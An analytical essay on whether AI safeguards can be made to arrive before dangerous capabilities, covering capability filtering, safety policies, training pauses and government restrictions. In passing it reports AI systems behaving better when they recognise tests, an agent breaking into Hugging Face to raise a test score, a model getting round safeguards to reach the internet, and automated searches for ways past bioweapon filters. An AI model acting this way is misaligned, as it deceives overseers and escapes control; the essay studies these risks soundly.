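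AI may well become good at capabilities research sooner than at interpretability research, because success in capabilities research is easier to measure. An agent trying to make a program faster can time it, but an agent looking for hidden aims in a new model can't check its answer, since nobody knows whether the model has any.

Where safety work does have a clear score, AI can already do it very quickly. Anthropic built an automated system to find ways past the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons. It compared the system with outside experts who had competed for cash rewards, using eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took one or two days, while the experts took weeks or months, and Anthropic met this roadmap goal almost three months early. The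 result is encouraging for interpretability mainly if researchers can turn more of the field into tasks with a clear score. One way to do that is to test agents on models with planted aims, although an agent that learns to find planted aims may still be bad at finding real ones.

Using AI agents for safety research creates a further difficulty, because the agents may have harmful aims. An untrustworthy agent could leave a weakness in the inspection method meant to catch it. People would have to check its work or use a weaker model they trust more, and either would reduce how much the agents speed up safety research.

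The safety tax is also likely to change over time. AI systems about as capable as people would have trouble gaining power without anyone noticing, so keeping them safe may take relatively little extra effort. By the time AI is vastly more capable, earlier systems may have worked out good ways of supervising it. The tax may be highest in between, when AI is moderately superhuman and has automated some kinds of research but not others. Interpretability methods that are ready for today's agents could be out of date by that stage, when they matter most.

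### Whether interpretability also speeds up capabilities

All these calculations assume that work on interpretability doesn't bring dangerous agents closer. Premise 4 requires this spillover to be small. In the first example, doubling the pace brings the safeguard forward by three years. If it also brings dangerous agents forward by a third of that, or one year, developers have to wait two years for the safeguard instead of one.

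The worry is that research explaining a model's failures also helps engineers fix them, and that the findings can easily reach those engineers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both of which build leading models. The recent change of aims may increase the overlap between safety and commercial work, since finding the cause of an unwanted behaviour helps make a model safer and also helps sell a more reliable product. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from interpretability, and encouraged competitors to invest in it if they didn't want that to happen.

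The opposing argument is that AI developers have made a great deal of progress while understanding very little about their models. They have mostly used more data and computing power and kept whatever raised the scores, so a lack of understanding may not be what holds them back. Interpretability's practical successes so far are also mostly diagnostic. For example, the discovery that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved better when it recognised a test did not make the model better at coding.

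The evidence suggests that interpretability methods that only detect problems advance capabilities a little, and that methods that explain failures well enough to fix them advance capabilities more. Funders who care whether interpretability or highly capable agents arrive first could therefore favour tests for hidden aims over general debugging, although the same tool will often do both.

Interpretability could also bring dangers forward by making people more willing to use AI. Amodei notes that the opacity of AI models keeps them out of some financial and safety-critical work, and that the law sometimes requires explanations that developers can't yet give. Better explanations would remove those obstacles. In the earlier example, a test that catches half of the harmful models lowers the chance that an approved model has a harmful aim from 10% to 5.5%. But if the test reassures a developer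 enough to deploy two such models instead of one, and their risks are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.945² ≈ 11%.

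## Whether one AI capability can be advanced or withheld without the others

Interpretability findings might bring dangerous agents closer by helping engineers build them. Two capabilities of a single model can be linked more directly, because developers usually train both at once. A company that wants AI to forecast epidemics may end up with AI that can also write malware. Premise 4, that researchers can advance the protective capability without bringing the dangerous one closer, therefore depends on whether developers can give a model some abilities and leave out others.

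### Why capabilities tend to arrive together

Language models first learn to predict text, a stage called pretraining. Predicting the next line of a program takes some knowledge of programming, and predicting the next sentence of a virology paper takes some knowledge of virology, so the same procedure teaches both. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that after the early stages of training, its model had broad knowledge and competence but no settled way of behaving or carrying out long tasks.

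Improvements in one capability can spread to others during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to good results. The Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3.1 Pro model on hundreds of kinds of task at once, and its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports gains in all of them. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on images also raised an earlier model's scores on two text-only tests.

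A model that answers questions can even become an agent without any change to the model. A short program gives it a goal and asks for the next action, carries out that action, shows the model the result, and asks again. Whether this works depends mainly on how often the model makes mistakes. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and any error ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes

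0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes about 90%. An improvement that people asking single questions would hardly notice can therefore turn a poor agent into a useful one.

### How closely test scores move together

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed the scores of 96 model configurations (each one model at one setting of reasoning effort) on 12 tests, taken from a public leaderboard in July 2026. The correlation between two tests is 1 if they rank the configurations identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

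A single underlying score accounted for 79.4% of the variation in the results, which is about what the correlations imply. If every pair of tests had a correlation of 0.79, one score would account for

(1 + 11 × 0.79) ÷ 12 ≈ 81%

of the variation, compared with about 8% if the tests were unrelated. The figure is 75% for 156 models and ten tests in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which uses the same leaderboard, and 90% for 19 models and five tests in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

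Four of Zhu's tests measured paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. Scores on these tests didn't cluster separately from scores on the others, so models that were good at answering questions were generally good at carrying out tasks too. This suggests it would be hard to build an excellent adviser that is a poor agent.

However, these figures describe the models that companies chose to build, and most of those companies wanted every ability at once. Height and vocabulary both increase as children get older, but reading to a child less wouldn't stunt its growth. Release date similarly explains about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. After Zhu adjusted for it, that factor's share of the variation the tests have in common fell from 74.5% to about 60%. This is still a large share, but models released in the same month also differ in how much their developers spent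 on them, and more spending tends to improve every ability.

Models also differ in their relative strengths. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mentions that Anthropic's Claude models are often strong at coding but weaker at vision and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a coding test and a test of difficult general knowledge, though some of its correlations are based on as few as five models.

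Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has nearly 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. But Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reported that it scored 32.2% in a British and American evaluation of hacking, while top American models averaged 76.2%. One dangerous ability can evidently lag well behind a model's other abilities. Three months later, however, K3.1 Pro was far better at hacking, even though Moonshot had tried to limit that ability.

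### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Deliberately leaving material out of training is a better test of whether capabilities can be separated than any correlation. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run or modify it. According to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general coding. It didn't want to release a model that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

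Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect easy to see. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

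The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still kept most of the improvement over K3:

(81 − 33.3) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 83%.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, adds that Moonshot had seen hacking ability rise steadily as it increased the later training, and traced the rise to security material in the data and tasks. Removing that material had only a limited effect, so much of the ability probably came from general programming. A model that can read a large program, guess how it might fail and persistently test the guess already has most of what hacking requires.

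The cuts might have worked better if Moonshot had made them earlier. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more training, so the cuts couldn't remove anything K3 had already learned.

### Removing biology and medicine

Filtering has worked much better on specialised knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They removed biology documents that could be relevant to biological weapons from some models' training data, and compared these models with one trained on everything. The strictest filter removed 8 to 9% of all documents. In one of the two test formats, the filtered models scored no better than random guessing on the removed topics. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

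In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical content from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Their largest filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of models that work with proteins instead of text.

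| Study | Largest model | Effect on the removed subject | Cost to other abilities | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Chance level in one test format | None observed | Substantial resistance, up to 300 million tokens (pieces of words) |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | About chance level on two sets of medical exam questions | None noticeable | Ten times as resistant as a leading method of removing knowledge after training |
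| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Larger models gained only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations | Almost none | Performance restored for about $80 |

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported a less drastic result in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They removed information about weapons of mass destruction from a model's pretraining data. This reduced its accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved its beneficial abilities.

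Much of the apparent contradiction in the table's last column comes from differences over what counts as expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood more than ten times as much further training as earlier safeguards had. Maiwald and colleagues note that the computing for such a run would still cost less than $100 for anyone who has suitable data. The data may be the real obstacle. The dataset O'Brien and colleagues used and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and the data was deliberately fairly harmless.

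Models trained on data filtered to remove dangerous information can still use that information if someone gives it to them. An agent with a search tool may therefore be able to look up the missing information, although a person could use the same tool directly.

Rathi and Radford's study and the protein study both found that filtering works better on larger models. As models gain parameters, those trained on unfiltered data get much better at the filtered subject, while those trained on filtered data improve less. But Kimi K3 is about 400 times as large as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a very capable model might work out the missing facts from those it did learn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats this as an open question. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering to work for a time and then fail as models improve.

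According to the same report on open problems, filtering training data seems to build lasting safeguards when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a narrow topic or a tendency such as toxicity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says filtering is effective against some unwanted capabilities, but warns of high costs and errors. Pursuing goals is more like a tendency than a body of facts, so developers probably can't keep a model from becoming an agent by leaving out documents about agents.

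Filtering out a whole field may hold back safeguards along with dangers, since a model that knows no virology can't help anyone design an antiviral drug. Developers could instead confine the risky knowledge to a small part of the model during training, then give trusted users the whole model and everyone else a version without that part. Anthropic has experimented with a method called GRAM for controlling access to such knowledge, but hasn't tested it at the scale of its leading models. The company warns that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

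### Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very advanced AI could be a large collection of services rather than a single agent. Each service would do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, and then stop. Developing new services would itself be a service, so people could automate AI research without building anything with long-term goals of its own. If AI developed like this, planners could choose which services to fund first.

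So far AI companies have mostly trained one model for many tasks, which is the opposite of Drexler's idea. Part of his idea still works, because a company can run a general model as a limited service, giving it one task, a short time to do it and no access to anything else. This restricts what the model does without changing its capabilities, so the restriction disappears if somebody steals the model or the company decides to lift it.

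Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to change how AI systems are trained. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without having goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Training would not reward the system for imitating or pleasing people, because Bengio thinks this is how current models pick up goals.

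Besides helping with research, a Scientist AI could act as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent did anything, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was below a limit. The limit would have to be very low. If it were one in 10,000 and an agent took 1,000 actions, each just below the limit and with independent risks, the chance of at least one serious harm would be

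1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop the idea with about $30 million in donations. The 2025 paper is a research plan, so it can't show how capable a Scientist AI would be. A Scientist AI used as a guardrail would have to predict the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does, so work on the guardrail can't fall far behind work on agents.

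### Forethought's proposal

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a short, unfinished proposal from the research organisation Forethought, seeks a similar separation through law. It treats the automation of AI research as the most worrying capability, because that could speed up everything else and leave people very little time to respond. Many plans for an international AI project would give the project control of all training above a certain amount of computation. This proposal would give it a monopoly only on training that is above the threshold and also aims either to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens.

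The author doesn't put a number on the threshold, but wants it high enough to affect only a handful of companies. Governments could require permission for every training run above it, or allow such runs but outlaw any resulting model that meaningfully improves the automation of AI research. The international project could audit a model's capabilities regularly during training, or place its own supervisors inside the company. The author thinks companies would have little incentive to cheat.

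Governments would meanwhile encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education and negotiation. They could offer grants and prizes, build the tools themselves, or make advance market commitments, which are promises to pay for a product if someone develops it.

The author worries that the rules might not cover every dangerous capability, and that third parties might be able to turn a permitted model into a prohibited one with a little more training. The threshold makes the second problem worse. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the threshold is 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, that a company uses twice that amount to train a permitted model, and that somebody else can teach the model to do AI research with 1% more computation. This extra training uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, so the rule doesn't apply to it unless regulators also count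 the original training.

AI research consists largely of writing programs, running experiments and interpreting the results, and companies want AI to do the same things for ordinary software. If AI research ability resembles hacking ability, leaving research tasks out of training will remove only a modest part of it. Auditors would then find that many good coding models meaningfully improve the automation of AI research, and under the proposal governments would have to ban valuable products or interpret "meaningfully" very generously. Restricting who uses powerful models for AI research might be easier than keeping the models from being capable of it.

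A milder version of this problem applies to the rewards. Forethought's author hopes for systems that are superhuman only in the helpful areas, just as existing programs are superhuman only at chess or Go. A chess program can be that narrow because it needs to know only chess, but forecasting a war takes knowledge of history, economics, weapons and the people in charge. The obvious way to get a better forecaster is therefore to train a better general model.

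The subsidy's effect on the order of arrival therefore depends heavily on how companies earn it. Suppose it brings a good forecasting tool forward by a year. If companies do this by training a better general model, dangerous capabilities might get perhaps 90% of the same speed-up, so the tool arrives only about five weeks earlier relative to them. If companies instead add forecasting data and a better interface to an existing model, dangerous capabilities might get 20% of the speed-up, and the tool's relative gain is nearly ten months. Funders could encourage the second approach by paying for improvement over whatever general models can already do.

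### Gwern Branwen's argument that tools become agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that people won't keep AI as a tool for long because agents are more useful. The argument has two main premises and needs two more to count against the proposals above.

The first premise is that customers will prefer agents, since having a person approve and carry out every recommendation slows the work down. If a tool takes one minute to make a recommendation and a person takes nine minutes to check it and act on it, making the tool instant would save only a tenth of the time, while removing the person would save nine-tenths. The rapid growth of agent use inside OpenAI fits this premise well. The premise is weaker where mistakes are costly or the law requires a person to take responsibility, and customers there may pay for a slower tool.

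Branwen's other main premise is that agents will be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to examine and which experiments and calculations to run. The success of reinforcement learning supports this. But a system that chooses its next calculation doesn't need preferences about anything outside the computer. For example, a program can search for a proof intelligently without having any preference about how the proof is used. Bengio's plan depends on keeping these internal choices separate from goals in the world, and it is unclear whether that is possible in a system as capable as the best agents.

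For the argument to count against building only tools, tools must also be easy to turn into agents. This seems true, since a short program can be enough. Even a perfect Scientist AI could be turned into one, because somebody could ask it which action would best achieve a goal, take that action and ask again. The AI would still have no goals of its own, but the AI and this loop together would behave much like an agent with that person's goal.

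Finally, the argument depends on people being free to make the conversion. Branwen describes what competition will produce if nobody interferes, but governments can interfere. The argument therefore shows only that building Bengio's system won't stop others from building agents, not that the system is impossible or useless. A Scientist AI that arrived early could still help people supervise those agents, but only if its developers could make it very capable without revealing how to make agents more capable too. Brain emulation faces the same problem, because work on it could reveal how to build brain-inspired AI.

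### How long separation can last

Leaving a specialised science out of a model looks feasible, at least at the sizes researchers have tested. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers, the gap can last until the model can look up or work out what is missing. If the developer publishes the weights, the gap lasts until someone with suitable data retrains the model. That may take years if few people have the knowledge, but hardly any time if the knowledge is easy to collect.

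Hacking and AI research are much harder to separate from general programming, and withholding them from one model only delays them until another developer offers them. Moonshot's cuts brought K3.1 Pro's score below that of DeepSeek's open model, so hackers may have been denied a better model, but they still had a good one. Closed models give a little more time. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that open models are four to seven months behind the leading closed ones, compared with six to ten months at the start of 2025. If a safeguard is two years behind a danger, a delay of four to seven months covers less than a third of the gap.

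A company that controls all access to a capable model can easily keep it from acting as an agent, but the company has to give up the model's most profitable use for as long as the separation is meant to last. Building better forecasting or negotiation tools on existing models doesn't require giving up that use. The tools' head start over dangerous capabilities will probably be short, since the next general model may match the tools without any special work, but governments can use them in the meantime.

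## Who could hold a capability back, and for how long

A developer that can't leave a dangerous capability out of its models can still delay training, releasing or using its next model. Premise 5 is that those able to build a dangerous capability will wait, or that somebody can make them wait. Whether waiting helps depends on which step they delay and what continues in the meantime.

### Safety policies that make a capability conditional

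Some AI companies publish policies that name dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. A company that keeps such a promise satisfies premise 5 for its own models, however long the safeguards take.

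Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise in February 2026. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem, because if a careful developer stops and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic therefore commits to some measures whatever its rivals do, and recommends a more demanding set to the whole industry without promising to follow it alone. Some further commitments apply only if Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following the recommendations too.

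Anthropic has already had to apply this arrangement to its threshold for automated AI research, which a doubling in the pace of AI progress can meet. If effective computing power grows 9-fold in a normal year, it grows 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic declared the threshold met on 10 November because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had seen in current ones. The measures it had listed for itself include security projects, monitoring, alignment checks and published risk reports, all of which it can carry out while training continues.

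### A safety roadmap with dates

The same policy requires Anthropic to publish its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the closest thing in AI to a dated plan for safeguards. The roadmap covers only Anthropic, which calls its contents public goals rather than hard commitments. The table combines the current roadmap with the archive in Anthropic's *Previous goals*.

| Goal | First target date | Result by 19 October 2026 |
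|---|---|---|
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
| Start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two under way by 2 April |
| First phase of a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September, then broadly met |
| Prototype that traces an output to a particular model | 30 September 2026 | Met |
| Alignment checks, including interpretability | 1 October 2026 | Partly met, then retired |
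| Automated search for ways past biological-weapons filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October 2026 |
| Central, monitored records of all critical AI development | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Automated investigation of attempted misuse | 1 January 2027 | Pending |
| Broad upgrade of the company's security | 1 July 2027 | Pending |

This is a decent record, although Anthropic assesses its own progress. It did best on goals it could meet by writing a report or building a prototype. The only goal it retired without setting a new date was the alignment goal, which is closest to what people hope a safety roadmap would deliver.

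The roadmap also doesn't schedule every safeguard to arrive before the capability. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams "as soon as early 2027", and expects to have met most of its goals by then. But the broad security upgrade isn't due until July. When the company declared its threshold met in November, the last three goals in the table were still pending. Missing a date doesn't delay the next model, because the roadmap doesn't make training wait for the goals.

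Opinions differ on whether this is worse than the old promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes the added transparency and prefers honesty about constraints to a commitment that the company wouldn't keep in practice, but it also raises the worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks the new policy leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Mowshowitz's complaint matters more for premise 5, because a company can be open about its plans and still not wait.

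### The training delay of November 2026

Anthropic then chose to delay its next model. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected stopping AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argued for slowing it down. According to the main announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic had put off pretraining the model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He may extend it if progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

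Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days.

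OpenAI has also paused training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a halt in training after an AI system broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September because an internal model had got round its safeguards and reached the internet.

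So companies can wait, but each of these decided for itself when to start waiting and will decide when to stop. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a company has given up by waiting. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a trick like that.

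Amodei considers six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That closeness also limits how long one company can delay a capability on its own. Suppose (the dates are invented) that Anthropic would reach a dangerous capability in 12 months and its nearest rival in 13. If Anthropic waited a year, the rival would still reach it in 13 months, so the capability would arrive only one month later than it otherwise would have.

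### How six weeks become two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI, models how AI speeds up AI research. It estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

The main reason is that Anthropic's research doesn't stop. Its staff can keep looking for better methods and improving the models they have. A simple calculation, much cruder than the project's model, shows how little might be lost. Suppose the delayed model would have made research 6% faster. Doing without it for 42 days then costs

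42 × 0.06 ≈ 2.5 days

of progress.

A 14-day wait sets the company back more if it repeats the wait for every new model. The setback also grows as AI takes over the research, because two weeks without the newest model then slows the work more. Gould and Bostock (2026) also ran the project's latest model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, and the table includes their results for superintelligence.

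| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
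| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

None of these comes close to the extra "year or two" that Amodei had hoped to gain from pacing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

The estimates are medians of wide distributions, and Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. It could be much too low if progress depends heavily on large training runs. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which the length of tasks AI can handle grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computing power. If Anthropic's computing power had stopped growing for six weeks, that model would imply a delay of about six weeks. But the company can keep adding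 chips and use them for experiments, so the true delay is probably shorter even under this model.

The evidence on how much pretraining matters is mixed. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that shows pretraining results improving remarkably fast over the past year or so. They nevertheless find it plausible that further training could turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, postponing the next pretraining run would do little to delay that capability.

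A forecast of when capabilities arrive also leaves out what Anthropic does during the six-week delay. Better security for the weights will protect the next model from the day it exists, so the safeguard against theft may arrive before the capability, even if the delay is trivial.

### What the US government has held back

Governments can make companies wait, and the United States tried several ways to do so in 2026. In June, an executive order set up a voluntary framework for government access to top models before release, but explicitly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. The government then restricted OpenAI's models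 as well, according to Parekh's *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (2026).

The withdrawal kept the models from customers, but Anthropic had already trained them. A withdrawal can protect the public from misuse while a company repairs its filters. It comes too late if the danger is that the model has harmful aims, or that its developer uses it to build a more capable one.

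The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed on 29 September, sets deadlines but has not so far held back any capability. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, but they could make it easier to check whether companies keep to a later delay, if the auditors get enough access.

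Another measure holds back rivals. Since 19 November, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies have needed American licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to this computing power entirely. The rule doesn't slow the leading American models. It could give American companies more time to wait without being overtaken, or they could use the larger lead to keep going.

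The narrowest reported measure covered only cryptography. According to Digg's summary of an early December New York Times report, the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of 5 December.

| Measure | What it held back | For how long |
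|---|---|---|
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Release | 12 June to 1 July |
| White House accord | Nothing so far | |
| Chip rule | A rival's access to computing power | No end date |
| Request about cryptography | Research on one subject, if the companies agree | Unknown |

None of the four delayed the training of a leading American model. The longest delays to training have been the companies' own.

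### Lasers, cloning and online gambling

Older bans have lasted much longer. The agreement not to use blinding laser weapons was the first since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets to outlaw a weapon before anyone used it in battle. Sandberg reports wide support for the agreement and little interest in the weapons, though some states have developed lasers that dazzle people or blind equipment, which may partly get round it. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep, and hardly anyone wanted to use that technology either.

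AI differs most in how strong the demand for it is. Companies expect to earn a great deal from more capable models, and governments want them for defence. Even modest demand can defeat a partial restriction. After 1996 the US government stopped funding research that destroyed human embryos, but private funders kept the field going, and several states paid for it so that researchers wouldn't move abroad.

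AI is in some ways more visible than lasers or cloning, since training a leading model takes an enormous data centre. But an inspector can't tell from outside what the chips are doing, and a better training method may fit in a short file. Few companies can train a leading model today, which makes a capability easier to hold back. This helps much less once others can copy the result, and open models have been following the best closed ones within months.

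Online gambling may be a better precedent because plenty of people wanted it. In 2006 the United States stopped banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Determined gamblers found ways round the law, but it kept an online market aimed at Americans from growing. Restricting advanced chips could work in a similar way, since they come from a small number of suppliers and leading developers can't do without them. Sandberg also observes that bans work better on research and commerce than on technologies themselves, because researchers mostly work in the open and businesses avoid legal trouble. AI companies with shareholders and large data centres are among the easiest targets for a ban.

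### What a joint delay would need

Fudan University describes a proposed pause that would take effect only if well-resourced laboratories in several countries stop under the same conditions and others can verify that they have stopped. Chipmakers were kept from slowing down because each would have gained by being the only one to stay fast. The proposed pause avoids this problem, but only if cheating is detected quickly.

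How quickly depends on what cheating is worth. Take the invented payoffs for two rival chipmakers as monthly earnings. During a joint delay each company earns 3. One that secretly carries on earns 4 until the other finds out and resumes work, and then both earn 2. In a 12-month delay, a company that cheats from the start therefore gains 1 for every hidden month and loses 1 for every month after that, so cheating pays if it stays hidden for more than six months. If being alone at the front were worth 10 a month, cheating would pay after a month and a half, since

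7 × 1.5 = 1 × 10.5.

A delay is harder to enforce near its end than at its beginning. If two months remain and the original payoffs still apply, a company needs to hide its work for only a little over one month to benefit. This is a reason not to publish an end date, even though roadmaps are good at providing dates.

Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to train models past certain limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Of the proposals made in 2026, this one comes closest to having developers agree to put a safeguard in place before a capability.

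Larsen and colleagues support it, with reservations. A company could game the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. Auditors would notice that, but perhaps not a subtler trick. They would also need access to the companies' internal work, which is why Amodei wants evaluators to have roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has begun working with some evaluators. Its prototype for tracing outputs to a particular model might help them check a 14-day wait, which concerns what a company does in private.

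Larsen and colleagues worry more about research progress that builds up unused during a pause. Suppose developers stop training better models for 12 months but keep discovering better methods at the usual rate, and then need three months to catch up with the old trend. A capability due in month 6 would arrive just after month 13, while one due in month 24 would arrive on time. A pause like this helps only with dangers due during it or soon after, unless developers lift the limits gradually or the limits also cover research.

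Competitors also need legal permission to agree to hold a capability back, and the American chipmakers' antitrust exemption was for research. A law that limited everyone would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other. Anthropic plans to publish proposals on governing the pace of AI by 15 January 2027, or explain why it hasn't.

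### Whether a joint delay is attainable

The AI industry has shown more willingness to slow down than the chip industry ever did. In July, employees of the leading laboratories signed a letter asking for the means to pace AI, and Anthropic endorsed it (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities. Parekh notes that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, though Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days before. A government that wanted to hold them to it would have to deal with only a few companies and one supply chain. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* makes this point about the chip supply chain, and adds that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government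 could already require American companies to pace their work, with essentially no further preparation. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June suggests that the government can at least act fast.

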